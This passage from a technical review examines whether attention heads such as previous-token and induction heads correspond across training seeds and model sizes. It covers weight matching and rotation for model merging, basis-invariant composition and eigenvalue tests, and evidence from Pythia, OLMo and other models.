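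Bali and colleagues regard it as an advantage that best-match makes the Hungarian algorithm unnecessary. They are right if the question is whether a run contains a particular kind of head, which best-match is enough to answer. But checking whether two runs contain the same collection of heads requires counting them, which best-match can't do.

One-to-one matching can also be too strict. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a head can be split into two that each keep its W_QK and divide its W_OV in any proportion. If one run had the single head and another had the split pair, one-to-one matching would leave one of the pair with an unsuitable partner or none.

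### Rotating one model onto another

Researchers can also try to align the axes of two models' residual streams and then compare their weights directly. Most of this work comes from model merging, which combines two trained models by averaging their weights. To test the alignment, researchers mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measure how far the loss rises above the average of the two models' own losses, weighted in the same proportions. The largest rise is called the loss barrier. If paired heads did unrelated things, or did the same thing along different axes, their averages would usually be useless and the barrier would be high.

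Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, align the axes inside each head. For two heads with query matrices W_Q1 and W_Q2 and key matrices W_K1 and W_K2, they look for the rotation R that minimises

‖R^T W_Q1 - W_Q2‖^2 + ‖R^T W_K1 - W_K2‖^2

The rotation R that best aligns the two heads' query and key weights can be computed exactly. It comes from factoring the 64-by-64 matrix W_Q1 W_Q2^T + W_K1 W_K2^T as U Σ V^T, where U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ only stretches. R is then U V^T, which drops the stretching. A second rotation, found the same way, aligns the value and output weights. Biases are included as extra columns of the weight matrices.

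Zhang and colleagues pair heads by number and do not change the residual stream's axes. This is reasonable for most of their language experiments, because they fine-tuned the models they merged from a common pretrained model, so the models started with the same head numbering and axes. The benefits of matching varied. When they merged DeBERTa models by simple averaging and tested them on text from a new source, matching raised the score for recognising names from 10.80 to 23.30. For RoBERTa models on emotion classification, the score stayed at 35.87. For two image models, matching raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.60% to 10.22%, but guessing among the ten classes gives 10%, so simple averaging failed there with or without matching.

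Tran and colleagues provide better evidence that runs differ in their internal axes. In one set of experiments, they took a six-layer model with four heads per layer, then reinitialised and retrained only its first attention layer several times with everything else frozen, so all the versions shared the same stream axes. They paired the heads one-to-one, measuring the distance between two heads as the sum of squared differences between their query-key maps plus the same sum for their value-output maps. They then aligned the axes inside each pair. Renumbering the heads alone left 62–91% of the loss barrier, depending on the task and the position encoding. Also rotating the axes inside each head cut it to 10–16%, and refining those rotations into more general changes of basis cut it to 7–12%.

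Four heads in one model can be paired with four in another in 24 ways, so Tran and colleagues could also try every pairing. The pairing chosen using their distance measure ranked, on average, between second and fifth by loss barrier. Closeness of the two products is thus a good but imperfect guide to which heads can stand in for each other. With rotary encoding, the measure uses only the query-key map for two tokens at a relative position of zero, so two heads could agree there while scoring tokens farther apart differently.

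Freezing the other layers makes this a favourable case, because the later layers are fitted to a particular input and push every retrained first layer towards the same job. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models, they found low barriers only on small datasets. They found none on larger ones, including three collections of text for language modelling, despite trying many seeds and head pairings. This may be partly because the matching procedure they describe has no step that rotates the stream.

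Theus and colleagues fit a single rotation of the residual stream for the whole model, using the weights that read from or write to the stream in both models. They use the same kind of calculation that Zhang and colleagues use inside a head. After applying the rotation, Theus and colleagues compare W_QK and W_OV directly and pair the heads of each layer one-to-one. In a further step, called learned matching, they adjust the rotation and the pairings by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged model. These adjustments do not change the function that the second model computes.

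The tests used two small GPT-2-style models, each with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream, as well as small image transformers.

| Method | Loss barrier, GPT-2-style models | Loss barrier, image models on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.35 | 1.69 |
| Matching by weights | 1.57 | 0.36 |
| Learned matching, stream renumbered only | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.41 | 0.00 |

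The last two rows show that renumbering the stream's coordinates is not enough. Theus and colleagues also report that the eigenvalues of the fitted rotation are spread almost evenly around the unit circle, and take this to mean that the rotation is largely arbitrary. This is weaker evidence than the gap between the barriers, because a random renumbering of several hundred coordinates also has evenly spread eigenvalues.

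The language result is less complete than the image result. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a rise of 0.41 in the loss means that the averaged model gives the correct token about two thirds of the probability it would have without that rise. The barrier also describes the whole model, so it can't show that any particular pair of heads matches. Theus and colleagues report that the head pairings found from the weights hardly changed during learned matching. This suggests that pairing heads by the similarity of their weights gives much the same result as pairing them by how well they work in the averaged model, although learned matching started from the weight-based pairings and may have stayed close to them for that reason.

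A fitted rotation is never exact, because two training runs don't produce exactly the same residual stream, and its errors make heads look less alike than they are. Suppose two heads' query-key maps each respond to one destination direction and one source direction. If each of the first head's directions has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its counterpart after rotation, the similarity of the two maps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if the heads do the same job. A low similarity after alignment may therefore come from a poor fit between the streams, a real difference between the heads, or both.

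The method extends to models of different widths. A rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length one can place a 256-dimensional stream inside a 512-dimensional one without changing what the smaller model computes. Theus and colleagues aligned image models of these two widths, but the loss rose noticeably for mixtures close to the smaller model. They found a path without a barrier only by weighting the mixtures towards the larger model. The method does not yet handle differences in depth, since it pairs each layer with the layer of the same number.

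### Five ways for heads to correspond

A similarity score doesn't settle which respects matter. Trott takes his approach from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections even though nervous systems vary from one animal to the next. He proposes five axes along which components of different models might correspond:

- Functional: both components meet the same definition of what they do.
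- Developmental: they emerge at a similar point in training, for example after a similar number of tokens.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in a similar way, for example by using what a certain kind of head wrote in an earlier layer.
- Configurational: they correspond to a particular region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

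Two heads can match by one criterion, such as when they form in training, and differ by another, such as which layer they are in. In Pythia-14M, the smallest of the PolyPythias models, previous-token heads form at about the same point in training in every seed, but in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Someone who compared only heads in the same layer would wrongly conclude that some seeds lack a counterpart.

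The configurational axis is subject to the problem of stream axes. "The same region of weight space" is meaningful across two models only after someone has aligned them or replaced the raw weights with quantities that rotation doesn't change. On the relational axis, the risk is that the relation may already be part of a head's definition. Trott notes that an induction head works with a previous-token head by definition, so finding the two together in a second model gives no more evidence than finding the induction head there.

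Trott thinks the functional axis is probably the only one strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. Agreement on the other axes increases confidence, and disagreement can also be informative, as when the same kind of head appears later in smaller models. This seems right, but the verdict then depends heavily on how narrowly one defines the function. If the function is "attends to the preceding token", a head that copies the token's identity and a head that only detects commas count as the same. Trott grants that attention behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for establishing what a head does. A definition that also specifies what the head writes would separate these two heads, and researchers could still apply it to models of any width or depth.

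## How previous-token and induction heads work, in terms that need no basis

Functional definitions help compare models only if they don't refer to either model's arbitrary axes. The definitions of previous-token heads and induction heads meet this requirement. Together, these heads form a circuit that continues repeated text, so that after "black tea … black" the model predicts "tea". The equations for this circuit use only the heads' query-key and value-output maps and the model's embeddings.

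### The circuit on a five-token text

In the text START A B C A, START is a marker that opens every text, and A, B and C are arbitrary tokens. B followed the first A, so the circuit should predict B after the second A. It uses two heads in different layers.

1. The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it. At B's position it attends to A and writes W_OV^P e_A into the stream, where e_A is A's embedding and P marks the previous-token head. The stream at B now contains e_B + W_OV^P e_A, which is the token itself plus a record of the token before it.
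2. The induction head, in the later layer, computes its keys from this sum, so its key at B carries the identity of A.
3. At the last position the current token is A, and the induction head's query carries that identity directly. The query matches the key at B, and the head attends there.
4. The induction head's own value-output map, W_OV^I, turns e_B into a vector that raises the score of B as the next token.

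If the match adds 4 to the scaled score at B and every other score is zero, B gets 93% of the attention and each of the other four positions gets 1.7%.

The induction head compares the current token with each position's record of the preceding token, so it attends to the position right after the earlier A. The circuit needs two layers because heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the record must be in the residual stream before the induction head computes its keys.

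Without the START marker, the first A could attend only to itself, so the previous-token head would record A at A's own position. The induction head would then find two matches and divide its attention between A and B. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads also attend to the START marker, and do nothing, when the current token has not appeared before.

### The same steps as properties of products

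A previous-token head needs a W_QK that favours the position one step back. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, each head adds a vector of sines and cosines of the position to its input just before it computes queries and keys. Moving one token along the text rotates this vector p_i by a fixed rotation R, so

p_(i-1)^T p_j = p_i^T R p_j

The left side is largest when j = i - 1. A head whose W_QK acts on position vectors as a large multiple of R therefore attends to the previous token. In a model with rotary encoding, a head does this when the scores from the family W_Q^T R_t W_K peak at a distance of one token.

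For the induction head, we can write out the score between the last A and B in full. The last A follows C, so the previous-token head has added a record of C there. Ignoring layer normalisation and the division by 8, the score is

(e_A + W_OV^P e_C)^T W_QK^I (e_B + W_OV^P e_A)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The circuit relies on e_A^T W_QK^I W_OV^P e_A, which compares the current token with the token before the source. This is K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the key. The term that pairs the record of C with e_B is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the query. Of the other two terms, one involves both kinds of composition and the other, e_A^T W_QK^I e_B, involves neither.

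Replacing the individual embeddings with the whole embedding matrix W_E gives a table for every pair of tokens at once. The circuit then comes down to three conditions:

| Step | Product | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to the previous token | W_QK^P, applied to position vectors | The highest score is one position back |
| Matching | W_E^T W_QK^I W_OV^P W_E | Each row has its largest entry on the diagonal |
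| Copying | W_U W_OV^I W_E | Each column has its largest entry on the diagonal |

Each row of the matching table stands for a current token, and each column stands for the token just before the one the head attends to. Each column of the copying table stands for the attended token itself. None of the three products contains query, key or value coordinates, and a rotation of the residual stream cancels out in each.

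The stream at B contains a record of A, so the induction head also writes W_OV^I W_OV^P e_A, an example of V-composition. If the copying map acted on this record as it does on an ordinary embedding, the head would promote A as well as B. The circuit therefore works best when the induction head's W_QK reads the directions that the previous-token head writes to and its W_OV mostly discards them.

### The K-composition score

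Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly a later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output by

‖W_QK^I W_OV^P‖ / (‖W_QK^I‖ ‖W_OV^P‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Transposing W_QK^I gives the score for Q-composition, and replacing it with W_OV^I gives the score for V-composition.

A change of basis inside either head leaves its W_QK and W_OV unchanged. The score contains nothing else, so it can't change either. If a rotation O acts on the residual stream, the product in the numerator becomes

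(O W_QK^I O^T)(O W_OV^P O^T) = O (W_QK^I W_OV^P) O^T

Rotations don't change a sum of squared entries, so the numerator and both factors of the denominator stay the same.

Two heads with unrelated orientations still score above zero. If one head's maps are rotated at random relative to the other's, the squared score averages one divided by the width of the stream, whatever the ranks of the maps. For GPT-2 small, this gives a typical score of 1/√768, or about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimate a random baseline of this kind empirically, subtract it, and report that most pairs of heads compose much less than random matrices would. The directions used by different heads in the same model thus seem to overlap less than they would by chance, except where the overlap is useful.

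A high score can come from a single strong direction. Suppose the earlier head writes along two perpendicular directions, with strengths 10 and 1. A later head that reads only the strong direction scores 0.995, and one that reads only the weak direction scores 0.10, although each reads one of the two. Two heads that each have 64 equally strong directions score only 1/8, even when those directions overlap completely.

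*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) criticises the score for this weighting and for changing when an invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between the two maps. The second objection concerns the stream, since the bases inside the heads have already cancelled. Stretching some of the stream's axes more than others changes the score, although rotating them does not. In practice, the problem arises from the choice of where to store layer normalisation's learned rescaling. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's scores changed substantially after preprocessing that simplifies the weights without altering the model's output. Scores from two models are therefore comparable only after the same preprocessing.

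Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength. For K-composition it takes two 64-dimensional subspaces, the one the earlier head writes to and the one the later head's keys read from, and adds up the squared cosines of the 64 angles between them. The result ranges from 0 to 64 and averages about 5.3 for random subspaces in GPT-2 small. Changing a head's internal basis doesn't change either subspace, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the angles, so the kernel has the same invariances as the composition score. Its drawback is that a direction the head barely uses counts as much as one it depends on.

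Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two measures on a two-layer attention-only model. The kernel was large only for the two pairs that joined the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of those pairs and relatively high for many unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.84 for K-composition over all pairs of heads, but -0.11 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure. Their overall agreement therefore comes from pairs with little connection rather than the strongly connected pairs that researchers want to find.

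A high value by either measure also isn't specific to the induction circuit. In GPT-2 small, the kernel links a previous-token head in layer 4 to induction heads, but also to many other later heads. To show that a pair implements induction, one has to examine what the product does as well as how large it is.

### Eigenvalue tests for copying and matching

An eigenvector of the copying table is a mixture of tokens that the table simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. Positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) score a head by dividing the sum of the table's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

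A much smaller matrix gives the full table's nonzero eigenvalues. Moving the last factor of a product to the front preserves its nonzero eigenvalues, so the table W_U W_O W_V W_E shares them with the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. A change N of the value basis turns this small matrix into N (W_V W_E W_U W_O) N^-1, which has the same eigenvalues. A rotation of the stream cancels between neighbouring factors, as does any other invertible change of its axes, as long as the table includes layer normalisation's learned rescaling. The same reasoning applies to the matching table. The eigenvalue test is therefore less sensitive to the choice of basis than the composition score.

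Elhage and colleagues warn that the eigenvalue test can be wrong, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens when the head attends to them. For example, a copying table for a two-token vocabulary with rows (-1, -3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it passes the test perfectly. But its first column is (-1, 2), so attending to the first token makes that token less likely and the second more likely. This is possible because the eigenvectors, (3, -2) and (1, -1), are almost parallel. If they were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that attending to a token never lowers its own score.

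The test can also miss behaviour that might count as copying. If a head replaces "The" with "the" and "the" with "The", its table for those two tokens has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The eigenvalues are 1 and -1, so the head scores 0. What counts as copying is also open to some argument. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in slightly larger models that pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms without repeating any particular token.

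They considered two alternatives, the diagonal of the table and the share of tokens that raise their own score more than any other token's, but neither seemed fully robust to them. The sum of the diagonal doesn't help in the two-token example, because it always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Checking tokens one at a time catches the failure. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses this kind of check for matching, testing whether a token draws the most attention from an identical token along the path through both heads.

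The copying test and a positive matching table together identify induction heads. Passing the copying test isn't enough on its own. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, even though a one-layer model can't contain the induction circuit.

### The two-layer result and its correction

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer attention-only model. In their first measurements, the only significant composition was K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the current token and the token two positions back. The second-layer heads were the induction heads, and they still worked on a string of random tokens repeated three times.

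The weights were consistent with the proposed mechanism. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive its matching and copying eigenvalues were, and all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both were positive. They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition. They answered convincingly that a large product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and that selecting heads for large K-composition did not favour those with a copying W_OV.

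The composition measurements, however, contained an error that they corrected after publication. Their software for low-rank matrices was meant to compute the norm of

W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V

where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. To save time, it moved a factor from one end of the product to the other and computed, for example, the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T. That shortcut is correct for eigenvalues but not for norms.

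The faulty quantity also fails the invariance test. If M changes the later head's query and key basis, the rearranged product becomes M (W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T) M^-1. This preserves its eigenvalues but generally changes its norm. In a two-dimensional head, for instance, M = diag(10, 1) multiplies the top right entry by ten. Rewriting a head in an equivalent basis and recomputing its score would have exposed the bug.

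The rearranged product is large when the earlier head maps directions that the later head's queries read to directions that the later head's keys read. Matching requires this mapping, so the faulty score responded strongly to induction and filtered out most other composition. The circuit in the original account was real, and the corrected figure still showed the K-composition with the previous-token head at the same importance. But the model's wiring was less simple than it had appeared, because the figure also showed that two of the induction heads read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

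The correction does not affect another finding by Elhage and colleagues, because they reached it by ablation. They kept all attention patterns as they were in the unmodified model and removed the effects of heads that read another head's output through their values. The loss changed little, so V-composition mattered little in this model, even with all such pairs taken together.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during the training of a two-layer model in which two first-layer heads became previous-token heads and two second-layer heads became induction heads. In later stages of training, the induction heads' scores with the other first-layer heads dropped.

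### Defining the heads by what they do

Weight analysis becomes much harder once a model has MLPs, because a head may read the output of an MLP instead of token embeddings or another head's output. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random tokens:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
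- Copying: the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head gives to the tokens induction would predict. The test text is a start marker followed by a string of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times. For the copying score, the head's output is converted directly into token scores, and the result is the share of the increases that goes to the attended token. The previous-token score is the average attention from each token to the one before it in ordinary text. All three scores are averages over ten examples.

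Olsson and colleagues explain that, on ordinary text, a simple copying head might attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, even if they had never followed the current token in that text. They add that the scores form a continuum, so any cutoff is a choice. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found prefix-matching scores as high as 0.98 in Llama-3-8B, but only about 3% of its heads scored at least 0.3. They used prefix matching alone and noted that identifying true induction heads would require verifying their mechanism.

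The previous-token score also depends only on attention, so it doesn't show that the head writes the preceding token's identity, which the induction circuit requires.

In small attention-only models, heads' behaviour and weights agree well. For each later head, Olsson and colleagues added up its matching tables with all earlier heads, weighting each table by how strongly the earlier head attended to the previous token. They then summed the eigenvalues of the result, and this sum correlated well with prefix matching. Unlike the eigenvalue ratio, the sum also depends on the size of the weights, and its curve over training visibly bends when weight decay changes.

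The agreement doesn't mean that one previous-token head and one induction head do all the work. A head can pass both behavioural tests with more elaborate wiring:

- Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model to label images from examples. It developed three previous-token heads, each of which was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.
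- *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that in another small model, the information that induction heads use travels along several paths besides previous-token heads and embeddings.
- Some models match more than one preceding token, using an earlier head that attends further back. This lets the induction head prefer an earlier passage that shares two or three tokens with the present one.

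The definition also allows induction heads to differ in which earlier match they use when there are several. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and examined induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended most to the most recent repetition, another attended most to the first, and a third spread its attention about evenly. Their query-key maps must differ, but a score averaged over all the repeats can't distinguish them.

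A different training objective changes the circuit. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. The model cannot use the current token as its query at a hidden position. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found that small attention-only models of this type use records of neighbouring tokens for both the query and the key. For example, X A Y might appear somewhere in the text, and the model must fill the gap in X _ Y. A previous-token head records X both at the gap and at A. A later head matches the two records and copies A. Other heads do the same with Y, using records of the next token.

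The main term in the score is then

e_X^T (W_OV^P)^T W_QK^I W_OV^P e_X

which combines Q-composition and K-composition with the same earlier head. It too depends only on products. In one two-layer model, repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token by 3.59 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Removing the main previous-token head reduced this gain by 2.10, and removing the main next-token head reduced it by 2.11.

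### Matching by position

GPT-2 stores position vectors in the residual stream, which makes a second algorithm possible. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes it alongside the K-composition version. In the earlier example, START A B C A, the first A has position vector p_2 and B has p_3.

1. A duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, attends from the last A to the first and writes a copy of p_2 at the last position.
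2. The induction head computes its query from this copy. Its W_QK shifts the position one step forward, so the query matches a key that contains p_3.
3. The head attends to B and copies it as before.

Here the earlier head passes the position of the first A to the later head, which adds one to it. Elhage and colleagues compare such uses of position vectors to pointer arithmetic, in which a program computes with the addresses of stored items. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2. Their own models keep position information out of the residual stream, so they cannot use the mechanism, and neither can models with rotary encoding, for the same reason.

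If D marks the duplicate-token head and W_P holds one position vector per column, the relevant table is

W_P^T (W_OV^D)^T W_QK^I W_P

The position table's large entries should lie one place to the right of the diagonal. This pattern still depends only on products, and it doesn't change with the basis of either head or a rotation of the stream. But the tests for the K-composition circuit would miss it. The earlier head contributes through the query, so the K-composition score between the two heads can be low. An eigenvalue test on the position table would also fail, because a table whose entries all lie just off the diagonal has eigenvalues that sum to zero.

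A head of this kind and one that matches by content could therefore have the same prefix-matching and copying scores but quite different query-key maps. Their copying tables should be more alike, since both heads must raise the score of B once they attend to it.

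## Do previous-token and induction heads reappear across seeds and sizes?

Researchers have run behavioural tests for previous-token and induction heads on dozens of models. Most of these studies compare models of different sizes, with a single training run at each size. These comparisons give indirect evidence about seeds, since models of different sizes also start from different random weights, but they don't measure how much runs of the same size differ. The studies that compare seeds directly use smaller models.

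### Which models develop the heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Their small models had between one and six layers, with or without MLPs. Their six larger, "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers, 32 heads and 13 million parameters to 40 layers, 1,600 heads and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer and in no standard one-layer model. The one-layer result is a useful check on the test for induction heads, because the induction circuit needs two layers. If the test had found induction heads in one-layer models, it would have been detecting something else.

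A change to the architecture provided another check. In what Olsson and colleagues call a smeared-key model, each head mixes the key at a position with the key from one position earlier:

k'_j = s k_j + (1 - s) k_(j-1)

The model learns the mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. A key can then carry information about the preceding token without help from a previous-token head, so one layer should be enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, and two-layer models improved sooner than unmodified ones.

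Olsson and colleagues also trained a set of small models only on books and found the same transition. But models that shared a dataset were trained on the same examples in the same order, and no two of the 34 models differed only in their seed.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found heads that pass an induction test in several other model families. The models include a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, three Pythia models, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. They come from different codebases and were trained on three different text collections, so induction heads don't depend on one developer's data or training procedure.

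### When the heads form

In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measure this as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which rises from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in both small and large models. The change causes a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

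The snapshots are too widely spaced to show exactly how closely the timing agrees across sizes. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, and each snapshot comes after about twice as many training steps as the one before. For models with up to 16 layers, the nearest snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so two of these models could differ in timing by almost a factor of two without the snapshots showing it.

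*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads and MLPs that a model relied on for a task, then added up how strongly those heads behaved like induction heads. In most of the models, this behaviour appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, where Pythia's checkpoints are about a factor of two apart in training tokens. The researchers scaled each model's curve to its own values over training, so the curves show when induction heads appeared but not whether one model had more of them than another.

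Trott directly compared previous-token heads across nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). He calculated every head's average attention to the preceding token on sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and recorded the highest score in each model. This score began to climb at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, at all four sizes. For Pythia-14M, he also checked each story separately and found the same timing.

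A single smooth curve with training step as its only input explained 95% of the variance in scores across all 36 runs (R^2 = 0.95). This is weaker evidence of shared timing than it seems, because only three of Trott's 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000, and the first of those is at step 50,000. Suppose every model scored about 0.1 at the 13 early checkpoints and about 0.8 at the three late ones, with random scatter of 0.06 around both values. A curve that captured only this jump would have an R^2 of 0.95, even if the models had jumped at very different points between steps 1,000 and 50,000.

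The correlations between runs have the same weakness. They averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low and end high correlate strongly. Scores were already rising around step 1,000 across the seeds, which is better evidence of shared timing.

The evidence that previous-token heads appear at all is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the spacing of the checkpoints. If one run in twelve failed to develop such a head, 36 independent runs would all develop one only about 4% of the time.

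In larger models, previous-token attention started to rise earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The peak increased by 0.07 for each unit of log parameters. If the logarithm is base 10, the peak rose by about 0.1 from the smallest model to the largest. Part of this increase may come from taking the maximum over more heads, since Pythia-410M has 384 and Pythia-160M has 144.

Experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest why induction heads form abruptly and what determines when they form. Their two-layer model was given two labelled images and had to label a third from one of the same two classes. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to copy the right one from the context. For a long time it did no better than guessing between the two labels, and then it improved suddenly.

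A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and the loss is ½(1 - abc)^2. If all three start at 0.1, gradient descent initially increases a at a rate of only about 0.01, because strengthening one part barely reduces the loss while the other two are weak. The rate is about 0.1 if c is already 1, and 0.9 if b and c are both 1. Progress is therefore slow until all the parts have grown a little, and then it accelerates.

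Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into three parts: the previous-token head's function, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. When they held two parts in their fully trained state from the start of training, the loss for the remaining part fell much more smoothly. Adding image classes slowed learning of the matching, while adding labels slowed learning of the copying. Either change delayed the sudden drop in loss.

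So the timing depends on the data. All the Pythia models learned from the same dataset, which probably explains part of the agreement across sizes. Tigges and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn frequently useful tasks first, so models that share a dataset learn them at similar times.

### Where the heads form

Trott found much less agreement about position. The strongest previous-token heads were split between layers 3 and 4 among the Pythia-14M seeds. They had no consistent position across model sizes, although there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. On average, heads in later layers attended less to the preceding token.

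Trott also measured each head by dividing its attention to the preceding token by its attention to the current one. The timing results stayed the same with this measure, but the positional results changed, even though the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.68 in every model.

The strongest previous-token heads in Xu's models were also in different layers. Counting from 0, they were in layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2-style model, layer 3 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, and layer 5 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. These models differ in architecture and data as well as seed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the seed.

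Xu sees a different regularity here, with each of these three models having exactly one head with an extreme previous-token score. The score divides a head's attention to the target position by its attention to a typical other position. (The printed formula uses evenly spread attention as the baseline, but this would cap the score at about 255 for a 256-token text, and some reported scores are in the millions.) A head that gives 99.1% of its attention to the preceding token would score about 28,000, while one that gives it 99.99% would score about 2.5 million, so two heads that behave almost identically can have scores about 90 times apart. The pattern also fails in Pythia-1B, which has two heads with scores above a million.

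### Heads can exchange jobs during training

A function can also move from one head to another within a single training run. Tigges and colleagues found this in Pythia-160M's successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 was gaining it. Another head, in layer 4, began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion.

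Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model's method changed along with its heads, using a task in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the Pythia models, one group of heads copies the correct name. A second group steers the first away from the repeated name, and relies on induction heads or on heads that detect duplicate tokens.

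For each connection between groups, Tigges and colleagues compared the damage from removing the expected heads with the damage from removing every component that could affect the same step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this share stayed stable after the circuit formed, even as individual heads gained and lost their roles. Pythia-160M's circuit differed from those of other models in not using duplicate-token heads.

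If a job can pass from one head to another within a run, we have little reason to expect the head that does it to be in the same layer in the next run. More plausibly, the same kinds of head reappear and work together in a similar way. Tigges and colleagues did not test this across seeds, and they measured the method's stability on only one task.

Induction heads may be more stable than the heads that changed function. Xu tracked the GPT-2-style model as its training data switched from FineWeb to OpenWebText, and the same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after. This was a mild test, because both datasets are English web text and the second phase covered only about 0.5 billion tokens.

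### How many heads do the work

Xu also removed induction heads to see how much the models relied on them. Each test sequence contained 256 tokens, mostly filler. A random pair A B appeared once, and A appeared again at the end. The model succeeded if B was its top prediction. Xu generally selected heads that gave the position of B at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position. A head can meet this threshold with only about 16% of its total attention on that position. For the GPT-2-style model, Xu instead chose six heads from a ranking that used no task labels, and only three of them were induction heads.

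The table converts Xu's percentages into numbers of correct predictions out of 2,000. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads removed | Correct with all heads | Correct after removal | Correct after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 6 | 322 | 17 | 212 |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE, 7B in total | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

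In Pythia-160M, removing two heads lowered the number of correct predictions from 94 to 1. In Pythia-410M, it took 11 heads to lower it from 74 to 0. The relative drops are between 94% and 100%, but the models rarely succeeded even with all their heads intact. OLMo's 95% drop, for example, is from 20 correct predictions to 1. Even 20 is far more than guessing would give, since Xu drew A and B from 9,900 tokens, but the test measures only a small part of what these models can do with repeated text.

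The controls are also weaker than they appear. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated 70 of the 96 correct predictions, which Xu attributes to other heads in those layers that partly behave like induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing its random heads only from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores.

A single random draw can also mislead. For a larger set of 11 heads in Pythia-1B, Xu tried nine random controls. The intact model made 81 correct predictions, while the controls gave between 13 and 721. The lowest result is about what one might expect from removing real induction heads. Xu could not find a consistent explanation for the increases.

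OLMoE's result on ordinary text is more convincing. At positions where the next token had already appeared in the text, removing its four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

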